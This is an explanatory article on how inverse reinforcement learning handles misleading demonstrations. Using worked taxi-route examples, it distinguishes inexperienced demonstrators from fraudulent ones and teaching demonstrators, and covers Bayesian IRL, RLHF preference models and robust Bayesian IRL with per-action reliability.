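# Inexperience and deliberate fraud as sources of misleading demonstrations

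## What does a machine assume when it learns goals from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. Engineers use it when they want a machine to do a job well but cannot write down what doing it well means. Driving is the usual example. Abbeel and Ng (2004) chose it in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because a driver balances many goals at once, and it is hard to state exactly how much each one matters. Good drivers still balance these goals in practice, so a program can try to infer the weights from their driving.

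The people whose behaviour the program learns from are its demonstrators (much of the literature calls them experts), and a demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions someone took in them. The record alone does not show how those actions relate to the demonstrator's goals, so the designers have to assume a relationship. That assumption can fail because some demonstrators do not yet know the task well, and because others know it but depart from the best course on purpose. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) draws this distinction using taxi drivers as an example. The standard theory, which has to be explained first, leaves out both groups.

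### States, actions and value

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by collecting rewards. Its basic object is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state s (for a taxi, the stretch of road it is on) and picks an action a, such as a turn. The action leads to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and the agent receives a reward, a number scoring the step. For the taxis of Zheng and colleagues, every road segment has a negative reward that depends on such things as its speed limit and safety. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

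A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy yields the most total reward, including later rewards. Most authors multiply a later reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, but for a taxi trip of a few minutes one can set γ to 1, which removes the discount.

The quantity that matters most for everything below is Q(s,a), the value of an action. It is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the best policy from then on:

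Q(s,a) = (reward now) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Suppose a driver at a junction can take two routes to the passenger's destination. Route A begins with a slow street that takes 5 minutes and leaves 5 more minutes to drive. Route B begins with a fast street that takes 2 minutes but leaves 12. If only travel time matters and each minute counts as −1, Q is −10 for A and −14 for B, because Q includes the rest of the trip. The best policy in any state is to take the action with the highest Q, which here is A, although a driver who compared only the first streets would pick B.

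### Copying a driver and understanding one

Ordinary reinforcement learning computes a policy from a reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that best explains behaviour. The task reward is the function the learner is trying to infer, such as the true cost of each road.

A program can also learn from demonstrations without any reward. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, fits a policy that gives high probability to whatever the demonstrators did in each recorded state. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) distinguish copying, which learns "how" the expert acts, from IRL, which learns "why". They count IRL as a branch of imitation learning, which is reasonable because a program that has recovered the reward can then compute a policy and behave like the demonstrator.

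Cloning takes little effort but is brittle. One slip takes the program into a state that no demonstrator visited, where it has nothing to copy and slips again. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) restates a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues on how these mistakes accumulate. If the clone errs at rate ε on the demonstrator's own states, the best available bound on its mistakes over a trip of T steps grows with T²ε. With T = 20 and ε = 0.01, that term is 4. It drops to Tε, or 0.2, if the demonstrator can also supply the right action in the states the clone reaches.

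A recovered reward also stays useful when the world changes. If a road closes, a memorised turn into it is useless, but a program with a table of road costs can still plan a way round. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives this as the reason for preferring IRL when the aim is to learn a task from an expert. IRL has worked well on route choice. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied it to real driving behaviour in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in trips held back for testing, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026). The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters. Its builders fitted it to 110 million trips and reported a 16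 to 24% improvement in route quality worldwide.

Researchers have known from the start that behaviour alone does not identify a single reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that for any given behaviour, a large set of reward functions makes it optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is one of them, because then every policy is as good as every other. A less trivial example starts with the true road costs, subtracts 5 minutes from the turn that leads onto a certain bridge, and adds 5 minutes to every turn that leads off it. Any route over the bridge has the same total cost as before, so drivers behave exactly as they did, and observing them cannot distinguish the two reward functions. The difference shows only when the environment changes. If roadworks divert the turn so that it no longer leads onto the bridge, the altered function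 still subtracts 5 minutes for the turn but never adds them back, so its predictions go wrong. Rawat and Rust give the general form of this construction and also stress that reward functions that agree about today's behaviour can disagree about behaviour in a new environment.

So every IRL method needs some principle for choosing among the candidates, and it also needs a model of how people choose.

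### A model of imperfect choice

In the simplest model, demonstrators always take the action with the highest Q-value, or expected long-term reward. Real behaviour doesn't fit this model. Two drivers at the same junction with the same destination will sometimes turn different ways. The model gives the worse turn a probability of zero, so observing it even once rules out the true reward function.

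The usual repair is to let people err, but to make costly errors rarer than cheap ones:

P(a|s) = exp(αQ(s,a)) / (sum of exp(αQ(s,a′)) over all available actions a′)

This is the softmax rule, and people who follow it are called "Boltzmann-rational", after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula has the same form. The number α, here called the reliability, sets how closely choices track value. At α = 0, the demonstrator picks at random, so the actions carry no information about the reward. As α grows, the probability of picking the best action approaches 1.

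For the driver with two routes, take α = 1 with value in minutes, and let the driver be an honest expert who knows both roads and wants to get the passenger there quickly. Only the difference between the two values matters, so the probability of taking B is

P(B) = exp(−14) / (exp(−10) + exp(−14)) = 1/(1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.018

or about one trip in 56. If B were only a minute slower, the same driver would take it on 27% of trips. Halving α to 0.5, with the 4-minute gap restored, raises the figure from 1.8% to about 12%. The units matter too: had the example counted seconds, α = 1 would describe a driver who almost never tolerates the loss of even ten of them.

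Economists reached this formula long before machine learning did. They call it the multinomial logit, and Rawat and Rust trace it to McFadden's 1973 work on choice, which Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987. In the economists' version, the driver makes no mistakes. Each option has some extra appeal that day, such as passing a particular petrol station, which the driver can see and the observer cannot. If those extras vary in a certain way, the choices follow softmax probabilities from the observer's point of view. Bayesian IRL instead treats the same variation as error in optimising. The two interpretations define Q slightly differently, because a driver who expects tomorrow's extras will count them in today's value. In both, departures from the best route are independent from one trip to the next and don't favour any road for a lasting reason, and this similarity is probably more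 important for judging demonstrations than the differences are.

### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir turned the softmax rule into a method for learning rewards. Since many reward functions fit any behaviour, they do not look for a single answer. They begin with a prior, a probability for each possible reward function before any evidence, and treat each observed action as evidence that raises or lowers it. Their setting has one expert, and they make two assumptions about this person. The expert is trying to maximise total reward and is not, for instance, trying things out to explore. And the expert's policy does not change over time. The second assumption lets them multiply the probabilities of the separate actions, and Bayes' theorem then gives

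P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁|s₁,R) × P(a₂|s₂,R) × …

where each factor is the softmax probability under reward function R.

Suppose the learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses about the routes, that A is 4 minutes quicker or that both take equally long. A trip along A has probability 0.982 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so it nearly doubles the odds in favour of the first. After ten such trips the odds are about 850 to 1. One trip along B then cuts them to about 31 to 1, cancelling the effect of roughly five trips along A. The learner still favours the first hypothesis. The method is meant to tolerate such surprises, and Ramachandran and Amir list among its advantages that the expert need not be infallible, but at α = 1 a surprising action is still strong evidence.

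Nobody can list every reward function when the number of states is realistic, so their algorithm takes a random walk through the space of reward functions, spending more time where the posterior probability is high, and averages the ones it visits. They also proved that the best policy for this average reward minimises the expected loss from not knowing the true reward. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than the earlier algorithm of Ng and Russell. One of the simulated experts in those tests had learned the task by trial and error but stopped short of the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Both were still pursuing the reward that the method was meant to recover, so the tests show little about how it would handle experts pursuing a different one.

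Ramachandran and Amir define α as the degree of confidence one has in the expert's ability to choose good actions. They note that α could also be treated as uncertain, but take it as given for simplicity. This is a modest simplification for a single expert, but a much stronger assumption when the data come from a fleet of taxis, because the same value then applies to every driver and every turn.

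### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, relies on much the same model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how people compare outputs and mark the one they prefer, a reward model learns to predict those preferences, and the chatbot then learns to score well on the reward model without drifting too far from where it began. Nobody has to demonstrate anything, which Sun and van der Schaar see as the main practical attraction, since people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

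The formula that links preferences to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) gives as

P(first preferred to second) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

with r₁ and r₂ the rewards of the two outputs. This is the softmax rule again, with two options and reward in place of Q. A rater facing two answers whose rewards differ by 4 picks the worse one with probability 0.018, exactly as the driver picks route B. The counterpart of α is there as well. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the rationality parameter and notes that standard approaches hold it fixed, as a measure of how noisy human feedback is overall.

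Sources disagree about whether RLHF is therefore a kind of IRL. Sun and van der Schaar hold that it is, because it infers an underlying objective from human feedback. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists demonstrations and preferences as separate sources for a reward model. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, does not count RLHF as an inverse problem in the IRL sense. The disagreement seems to be mostly about how broadly to define IRL. A rater judges finished outputs while a driver acts step by step, which is a real difference, but in both cases the learner assumes that people are more likely to choose the better option, and that this likelihood grows with how much better it is.

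### The two trust assumptions

Zheng and colleagues said in 2014 that most existing work on IRL takes all demonstrations to be trustworthy, and they split this trust into two parts:

- All demonstrators are optimising the same reward function, and it is the one the learner wants to recover.
- Their actions consistently follow the best policy for that reward.

In the softmax rule, the first assumption makes the task reward the reward in Q for everyone. The second amounts to using one fairly high α for all the data. "Consistently" must allow for exceptions, since the rule allows for slips and the paper elsewhere uses the term "(near)-optimal". In the paper's notation, α runs from 0 to 1, and the ordinary version of Bayesian IRL used as a baseline sets it to 1 throughout.

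"Most existing work" described the field in 2014. By 2025, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis noted a growing recognition that poor demonstrators put errors into the data, and cited several methods that adjust how much influence a demonstrator has. Economists often add an assumption that is unstated in the list of two. This assumption, called rational expectations, is that people's beliefs about where their actions will lead match the facts. Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption.

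All of this holds for the honest expert, so the learner can run the softmax rule backwards. Out of 1,000 trips, about 982 go by A and 18 by B. The ratio is roughly 54.6, its natural logarithm is 4, and with α = 1 the learner correctly concludes that A is 4 minutes quicker. It can infer only the difference, not how long either route takes. Even the inferred difference depends on the assumed α, because the trips determine only α multiplied by the difference. If the learner assumed α = 0.5 for the same driver, it would infer a difference of 8 minutes.

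## How does an inexperienced demonstrator differ from a fraudulent one?

An honest, expert taxi driver knows the roads and drives for the passenger's benefit. Zheng and colleagues describe two drivers who each lack one of these qualities. An inexperienced driver is partly wrong about what each road costs, and so picks poor routes unintentionally. A fraudulent driver knows the costs but takes detours or slow roads on purpose to make more money. In the paper's account, most drivers are experienced and honest.

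According to the paper, the new driver breaks the trust assumption that everyone optimises the reward the learner wants to recover, and the fraudulent driver breaks the other, that actions follow the best policy. This pairing is ambiguous. Someone who detours for money is also optimising a different reward, profit, and may do so very consistently. The new driver also does not follow the best policy for the true costs. On a literal reading, both drivers break both assumptions, so the difference between them must lie elsewhere.

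### Three rewards

The difference is easier to see if "the reward" becomes three separate things:

- The task reward is, as before, the true cost of each road to a passenger who wants to arrive quickly.
- The believed reward is what the demonstrator takes the task reward to be.
- The pursued reward is what the demonstrator's actions in fact aim to maximise.

For an honest expert, the task's actual reward, the reward they believe it has, and the reward they pursue are the same, or at least lead to the same choices. An inexperienced demonstrator pursues the reward they believe in, but that belief is wrong. A fraudulent demonstrator understands the task's reward correctly but pursues a different one while appearing to serve the task.

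A driver choosing a route has to judge how many minutes it will take and how much each minute matters. An inexperienced driver misjudges the minutes but agrees with the passenger that they matter, while a fraudulent driver knows how long the route takes and cares about the fare.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) similarly separates what people want from what they believe. In one example, a person takes a roundabout route to a café, and the observer knows that a noodle shop in the area is closed. The person may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. If so, the walk is evidence that the person likes noodles, but not that the shop is open. Evans and colleagues list the 2014 paper among those that treat departures from the best course of action as random noise, and object that false beliefs lead people to depart from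 it in the same way repeatedly.

### The two drivers at the junction

Take the earlier junction, where route A needs 10 minutes and route B needs 14, and keep the reliability α at 1. Suppose a new driver thinks A takes 15 minutes, perhaps after meeting roadworks there once. This driver wants a quick trip and compares −15 with −14:

P(B) = exp(−14) / (exp(−15) + exp(−14)) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73

Now suppose a fraudulent driver knows both times, and the extra fare on B is worth 6 minutes of driving to them. Their own time still counts, since they cannot carry anyone else in the meantime, so B is worth −14 + 6 = −8 against −10 for A:

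P(B) = exp(−8) / (exp(−10) + exp(−8)) = 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

A driver can also be both ignorant and dishonest, wrong about which road is quicker and not simply trying to take the quicker one. The result depends on how the driver profits from cheating. Suppose the fare grows with the length of the trip at the same rate as before, so that each extra minute brings in 1.5 minutes' worth of money. A driver who wrongly thinks A is the longer road will try to cheat by taking it. To this driver A is worth −15 + 1.5 = −13.5 and B is worth −14, so they take A, the quick road, on 62% of trips and serve the passenger better than an honest novice does. But if the money comes from a shop on route B that pays drivers to pass by, and the payment is again worth 6 minutes, then B is worth −8 against −15 for A, and the driver takes B on 99.9% of trips.

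The table adds what a learner would infer from many trips if it took each driver for an honest expert.

| Driver | Value of A to the driver | Value of B to the driver | P(B) | What the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | −10 | −14 | 0.018 | A is 4 minutes quicker |
| Novice | −15 | −14 | 0.73 | B is 1 minute quicker |
| Fraudster, paid by length | −10 | −8 | 0.88 | B is 2 minutes quicker |
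| Ignorant fraudster, paid by length | −13.5 | −14 | 0.38 | A is half a minute quicker |
| Ignorant fraudster, paid by the shop | −15 | −8 | 0.999 | B is 7 minutes quicker |

An inexperienced driver and a fraudulent one lead the learner to the same kind of mistake, and it would be hard to tell them apart from a few dozen trips each.

### What each choice is evidence of

Suppose someone tells the learner which driver it is watching. The same turn onto B now supports quite different conclusions.

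A learner can infer something about a novice's goal from the turn the novice takes. A driver who wants a quick trip and thinks B is a minute quicker than A takes B with probability 0.73, whereas a driver who doesn't care about time takes it with probability 0.5. Seeing the driver take B once therefore raises the odds that the driver wants a quick trip by a factor of about 1.5. The turn gives no evidence about the actual travel times, because the novice acts on the believed ones. Whether A really takes 10 minutes or 20, a driver who wants a quick trip and thinks A takes 15 minutes and B takes 14 will choose B with probability 0.73.

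This assumes that the learner knows what the novice believes and that the belief is unrelated to the truth. Real novices are right about many roads, so their choices usually carry some information about travel times, though less than an expert's.

The fraudster's choice is evidence about which road is longer. Because the longer road brings the extra fare, this driver takes B with probability 0.88 if it is 4 minutes longer than A, and with probability 0.12 if it is 4 minutes shorter. A turn onto B therefore raises the odds that B is the longer road by a factor of 7.4, whereas the same turn by an honest expert would have lowered those odds by a factor of about 55. The fraudster's choice doesn't show what passengers want, because this driver would pick B just as often if passengers cared only about a smooth ride.

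So the learner should trust a novice about the goal but get travel times from a map or experienced drivers. With a fraudster, it should infer that the preferred road is the longer one and learn the goal from somebody else.

Applying the wrong correction does harm. If the learner assumes that the novice's favourite road is the longer one, it will happen to be right at this junction but wrong at every junction where the novice knows the roads. Supplying the true travel times does not help with the fraudster, who already knew them. The learner would then have to explain why someone who knows that A is quicker takes B on 88% of trips. If it still assumes that the driver is honest, it will conclude that the task is to make trips long.

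Some methods work without identifying the reason for a bad choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) lists limited skill, resource constraints and data corruption together as reasons demonstrators are imperfect. Its method takes a stated upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, and keeps all the reward functions that are consistent with every limit. In the taxi example, the novice loses 2.9 minutes per trip on average and the fraudster 3.5. If those figures are the limits and only the time gap between A and B is unknown, the novice's trips imply that B is anywhere from 4 minutes slower to 11 minutes quicker than A. The fraudster's trips imply anything from 4 minutes slower to about 30 minutes quicker.

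Both ranges contain the truth, which is an advantage when nobody knows why people are choosing badly, but neither shows which road is quicker. A learner told that it was watching the fraudster could work that out after a few trips.

Accident researchers reached a similar view about causes and corrections well before 2014. In *Errors and violations on the roads*, Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990) asked 520 drivers how often they did various wrong things while driving. The answers fell into three groups: violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. Violations declined with age but errors did not, and men of all ages reported more violations than women. Reason and colleagues concluded that violations need to be explained by motives and social setting, while errors come from how people process information. The data are self-reported, and the researchers acknowledge that women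 may have reported more lapses than men only because they were more honest.

Safety regulators distinguish inexperience from deliberate wrongdoing. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, attributes mistakes to inexperience or poor information. It recommends training and supervision, and calls disciplinary action inappropriate because nobody makes a mistake on purpose. Deliberate violations are only partly comparable to fraud, though. A driver who speeds commits a violation without necessarily deceiving anyone, whereas a fraudulent demonstrator has to appear to be trying to do the task.

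### Bad demonstrations without ignorance or fraud

Some departures from the best course come from neither inexperience nor fraud, and the simplest is a slip. A driver who knows the roads and means to take A can miss the turn while talking. All three rewards agree in this case, and only the action is wrong. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes slips and lapses as unintended actions that occur during familiar tasks, so experience doesn't prevent them. The softmax rule suits such passing errors fairly well, but a novice's false belief about A affects every trip until someone corrects it.

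Other demonstrators are honest but have a different goal. Zheng and colleagues tested their method on taxi data from Shenzhen to learn how drivers carry passengers to a destination. A tenth of their training trips were anomalous, including detours labelled by humans and trips by empty taxis. The driver of an empty taxi is looking for the next passenger and has no reason to take the shortest route. Zheng and colleagues call these trips anomalous only for their own purpose. The driver may know every road and is not deceiving anyone, and the natural correction is to sort the trips by whether a passenger was on board. An empty trip could even be a good demonstration for a learner being trained to find passengers.

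Temptation is harder to classify as inexperience or fraud. Evans and colleagues describe Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, passes a doughnut shop and stops there. She knew where everything was and was not trying to mislead anyone. The reward she pursued changed on the way because the doughnut was now close. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit is in a similar position. A learner that took these choices at face value would conclude that Alice prefers doughnuts and that the smoker is content to smoke.

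### Departing from the best course to teach

A good teacher also departs from the best course on purpose. In terms of the three rewards, teachers resemble fraudsters. They know the task reward, and what they pursue is not quite that reward. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a model in which the teacher's reward at each step is

pursued reward = task reward + κ × (increase in the learner's probability for the true reward)

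where κ measures how much the person cares about teaching. At κ = 0 the person simply performs the task. The fraudulent driver adds a fare where the teacher adds the learner's progress, so the teacher's departures tend to help the learner. Zheng and colleagues' description of fraud, as deliberately leaving the best policy for some purpose, would cover the teacher as well. It needs the further condition that the demonstrator only appears to serve the task.

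Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that doing a task as well as possible is not always the best way to teach it. They treat learning as a game between a person who knows the reward and a robot that doesn't. Both receive the person's reward, so the person gains if the robot learns it.

In their example, a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Someone who only wanted to do well in the first round would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot takes this for ordinary expert behaviour, it learns only that staples are worth more and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, the first round is worth 1.00. The robot expects that choice only from someone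 who values the two equally, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the first round to gain 4.1 in the second. The robot's conclusion is slightly wrong, since the values are not equal, but it is much closer to the truth than what it would have inferred from two staples.

The theorem shows only that such cases exist. To see how much teaching could help in a larger problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person steering a robot around a grid in which some areas were worth more than others. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that area was. An instructive demonstration visited the other good area too. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot learned more from the instructive demonstrations on all three measures they used. Teaching helped most when the robot expected the person's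 behaviour to be somewhere between random and perfect. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the demonstrations, and one that expected perfection could not distinguish between the many reward functions that shared the same best path.

In the taxi example, suppose a third route, C, takes 11 minutes. A flawless driver would never take it, so a learner watching this driver could not tell that C is a sensible fallback if A closes. If an instructor takes C on 27 trips in 100 and A on the rest, a learner with α = 1 will correctly infer that C is about a minute slower, though each of those 27 trips takes the passenger a minute longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in this way. If they are right, a departure from the best course may sometimes indicate more experience.

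Teaching can also limit the damage when the learner perceives less than the teacher does. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give an example with five cells in a row, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent must move one cell at each step, and the learner can perceive only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and alternate between the last two cells, which averages 0.75 per step. The learner can't distinguish this from doing the same at the left-hand end, which averages −0.75. A safer demonstration is to alternate between the middle cell and the one to its right. The teacher then earns only 0.25 per step, but the worst the learner can do by imitation is −0.25.

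### Do people teach like this?

*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people change their behaviour when they teach. In the first experiment, participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned money for reaching the right goal, and others earned it according to how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Although reaching the goal was enough to reveal it, those teaching a partner took a path that pointed clearly to one goal on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task.

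The second experiment used coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, and the demonstrators knew which. People doing the task went efficiently to the goal, while people showing it wandered across several safe colours and sometimes stepped back and forth between them. On average, the showing group returned 1.38 times to a tile they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. Ho and colleagues checked whether this was just sloppier behaviour by allowing any amount of noise in the ordinary softmax model, but a model of deliberate teaching still explained the showing group better. They then gave the recorded paths to a standard IRL algorithm that assumed people were simply doing the task, and overall it recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing.

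Human observers benefited too. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, gave the paths from the second experiment to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the path came from someone who was showing. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14, so most of the benefit came from the demonstrations themselves.

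In the tile experiment, though, people gave up almost nothing by teaching, since extra steps over safe tiles lost them no points and the two groups earned about the same. The experiment shows that people choose informative paths when they lose little by doing so. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a real loss to teach, as the theory says they sometimes should. A taxi driver with a paying passenger is much less free to take instructive detours.

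### The risk of assuming a teacher

If people teach, a learner that expects it might do better, because it can draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out. Milli and Dragan warn that this goes wrong when the person is not teaching. In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is always allowed and wants to find out whether walking on the grass is too. A teacher who wants to show that the grass is allowed always walks on it. A person who isn't teaching, and who may use either, picks the pavement half the time, and a robot that expects a teacher would then wrongly conclude that the grass is forbidden.

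Suppose the robot initially thinks walking on the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is an ordinary walker, it raises the probability that grass is forbidden to 2/3. If it assumes the person is a teacher, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. That certainty is unjustified if the person is actually an ordinary walker.

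Milli and Dragan proved that the pattern holds generally in games where the person and the robot share a payoff. A robot that wrongly assumes a teacher never does better than one that wrongly assumes an ordinary performer. The result follows from two comparisons. By definition, a robot that assumes ordinary performance does at least as well with a person who teaches it as with one who merely performs. With a person who merely performs, this robot also does at least as well as one that assumes a teacher, because it has the right model of the person.

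They also tested both kinds of robot on the data from the tile experiment. As the proof implies, the robot that assumed a teacher did worst with people who were only doing the task. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the other robot with people who had been asked to teach, though that difference was not significant. This seems to be partly because not everyone who was asked to teach did so. The model of teaching fitted only 70.0% of them better than the model of ordinary performance did, whereas the model of ordinary performance was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task. In simulations, however, a similar mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that assumed a teacher only to 90%, which was still higher than the other robot's. So real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

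A simulated cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) partly supports the warning. When the simulated person was noisy and not teaching, a robot that correctly assumed this prepared the right recipe 48% of the time, while robots that assumed the person was teaching did so 36% or 41% of the time. When the person was not teaching but never made errors, the robot succeeded 70% of the time with the correct assumption and 74% when it assumed a flawless teacher, though results varied so much between runs that this gap may mean little. The person's behavior affected success far more than the robot's assumption did. When the person taught, the pair succeeded at least 75% of the time under every assumption.

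It is therefore probably safer to read demonstrations as ordinary performance, even when some of the demonstrators are teaching. A learner that does this can still benefit from the teachers, as the standard algorithm did in the tile experiment. It loses that benefit if its designers filter out every deliberate departure as fraud, because the filter would remove the instructor's trips along C as well as the fraudster's trips along B.

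## What happens when both are treated as noise?

Zheng and colleagues distinguish the inexperienced driver from the fraudulent one but make no further use of the difference. They define noisy behaviour as actions that apparently disobey the best policy, which covers both drivers, and they handle it with a single method, robust Bayesian IRL (RBIRL). RBIRL estimates how far to trust each action, so that the learner can ignore the least trustworthy ones. The method assumes that noise is "sparse", meaning that most demonstrations are close to optimal and a few are badly off, but it assumes nothing about why people produce bad data. Zheng and colleagues expect sparse noise where nobody has screened the demonstrators.

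### What a few detours do to an ordinary fit

At the junction described earlier, route A takes 10 minutes and route B takes 14. Suppose ten drivers make one trip each, and two of them take B. A learner that sets the reliability α to 1 for every driver estimates the time gap as the value at which the softmax rule gives B a probability of 0.2. That value is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.4 minutes, while the true gap is 4 minutes. If six of the ten take B, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4 minutes, so the learner ranks B as the faster route.

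The table below shows the same calculation for a large fleet. As before, the novices take B on 73% of trips, and the fraudsters, who earn more on longer trips, take it on 88%. All the other drivers are honest experts. The figures are the minutes by which A appears quicker.

| Share of drivers who mislead | If they are novices | If they are fraudsters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
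| 30% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 70% | −0.1 | −0.5 |

A tenth of the fleet is enough to remove nearly half the gap, but road B looks quicker only once novices make up about 68% of drivers, or fraudsters about 56%.

Underestimating the time gap can still lead to bad advice. Suppose A has a toll that passengers consider as bad as 2 extra minutes. A is still better by 2 minutes, but a learner that estimates the time gap at 1.4 minutes will send people along B.

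The reward differences learned by chatbot reward models shrink in a similar way. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a set of human preferences and trained two reward models on the result. Swapping 16.3% of pairs halved the smaller model's average reward difference between the better and the worse answer. Halving it for the larger model required swapping 32.6%. At the junction, swapping about one honest trip in ten would halve the gap.

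### A reliability for every action

Ramachandran and Amir used a single α for all the data. RBIRL gives every recorded action its own α, which the learner has to infer. Zheng and colleagues compare this to a weighted regression with initially unknown weights.

To see why a low α protects the estimate, take a driver with α = 0.1. The probability that this driver picks B rises from 0.018 to

P(B) = 1/(1 + e^(0.1 × 4)) ≈ 0.40

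which is not far from a coin toss. At α = 1, one trip along B divides the odds that A is 4 minutes quicker, as opposed to equally long, by about 28. At α = 0.1 it lowers them by only a fifth. If someone told the learner that the two drivers who took B had α = 0.1 and the other eight had α = 1, its estimate of the gap would go from 1.4 minutes to about 4.2. It is partly luck that this lands so close to the truth, because eight trips along A and none along B would fit any large gap.

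Nobody tells the learner how reliable each action is, and if it could choose the reliabilities freely, it could dismiss any inconvenient trip. It needs a prior, a statement of which reliabilities are plausible before it has seen the action. For sparse noise, the prior should put most actions near α = 1 but give a meaningful probability to a few being near 0.

Zheng and colleagues found no standard distribution between 0 and 1 with this shape, so they rewrote α in terms of another number:

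α = exp(−γ²)

This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor, which usually goes by the same letter. When γ is 0, α is 1, and as γ moves away from 0 in either direction, α falls towards 0. The prior on γ is a Laplace distribution:

P(γ) = (β²/2) × exp(−β²|γ|)

The Laplace prior has a sharp peak at 0, which favours reliable actions, and long tails, which keep very unreliable ones possible. The constant β sets how quickly the tails fall. The tails of a Gaussian, or bell curve, fall much faster. With β² = 1.5, the value in the paper's experiments, the Laplace prior gives a 10% chance that an action's α is below 0.1, while a Gaussian of the same height at 0 gives only a 0.4% chance.

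The difference matters once a surprising action turns up. Suppose the learner currently thinks that A is 4 minutes quicker and then sees a trip along B. Under the Laplace prior, it estimates that trip's α at 0.28 on average. Under the Gaussian, the estimate is 0.56, because the learner can hardly believe in an action as unreliable as this one looks, and the trip goes on influencing the reward. (These figures leave out a second setting, which weakens the prior further.)

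### Estimating reliability and reward in turn

The learner now has a circular problem. It needs the reward to judge which actions are unreliable, and it needs the reliabilities to estimate the reward. RBIRL uses a standard approach called expectation–maximisation, which alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess at the reward function.
2. Holding that reward fixed, work out for each action which values of γ are plausible, given the prior and how well the action fits the reward. This gives an expected α for the action.
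3. Holding the reliabilities fixed, re-estimate the reward. Actions with a low α count for little.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reward stops changing.

Step 2 has no exact solution, so Zheng and colleagues approximate one by treating the Laplace distribution as a mixture of Gaussians of many widths, which are easier to sample from. In their experiments, this took fewer than 80 samples on average and usually settled within 10 rounds. Step 3 uses the original Bayesian IRL method's random walk through reward functions. The learner ends up with a reward function, along with a reliability estimate for every action.

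When two of the ten single trips are along B, the best-fitting gap after allowing for all possible reliabilities is about 2.3 minutes. This is closer to the true gap of 4 minutes than the ordinary fit's 1.4, but still well short of it, because a single choice is little evidence of a driver's reliability. The two trips along B could come from unreliable drivers, or from ordinary drivers on roads that differ by less than 4 minutes. If six of the ten trips are along B, the same calculation makes B about 0.6 minutes quicker, slightly worse than the ordinary fit's 0.4, because the learner has begun to discount the honest drivers.

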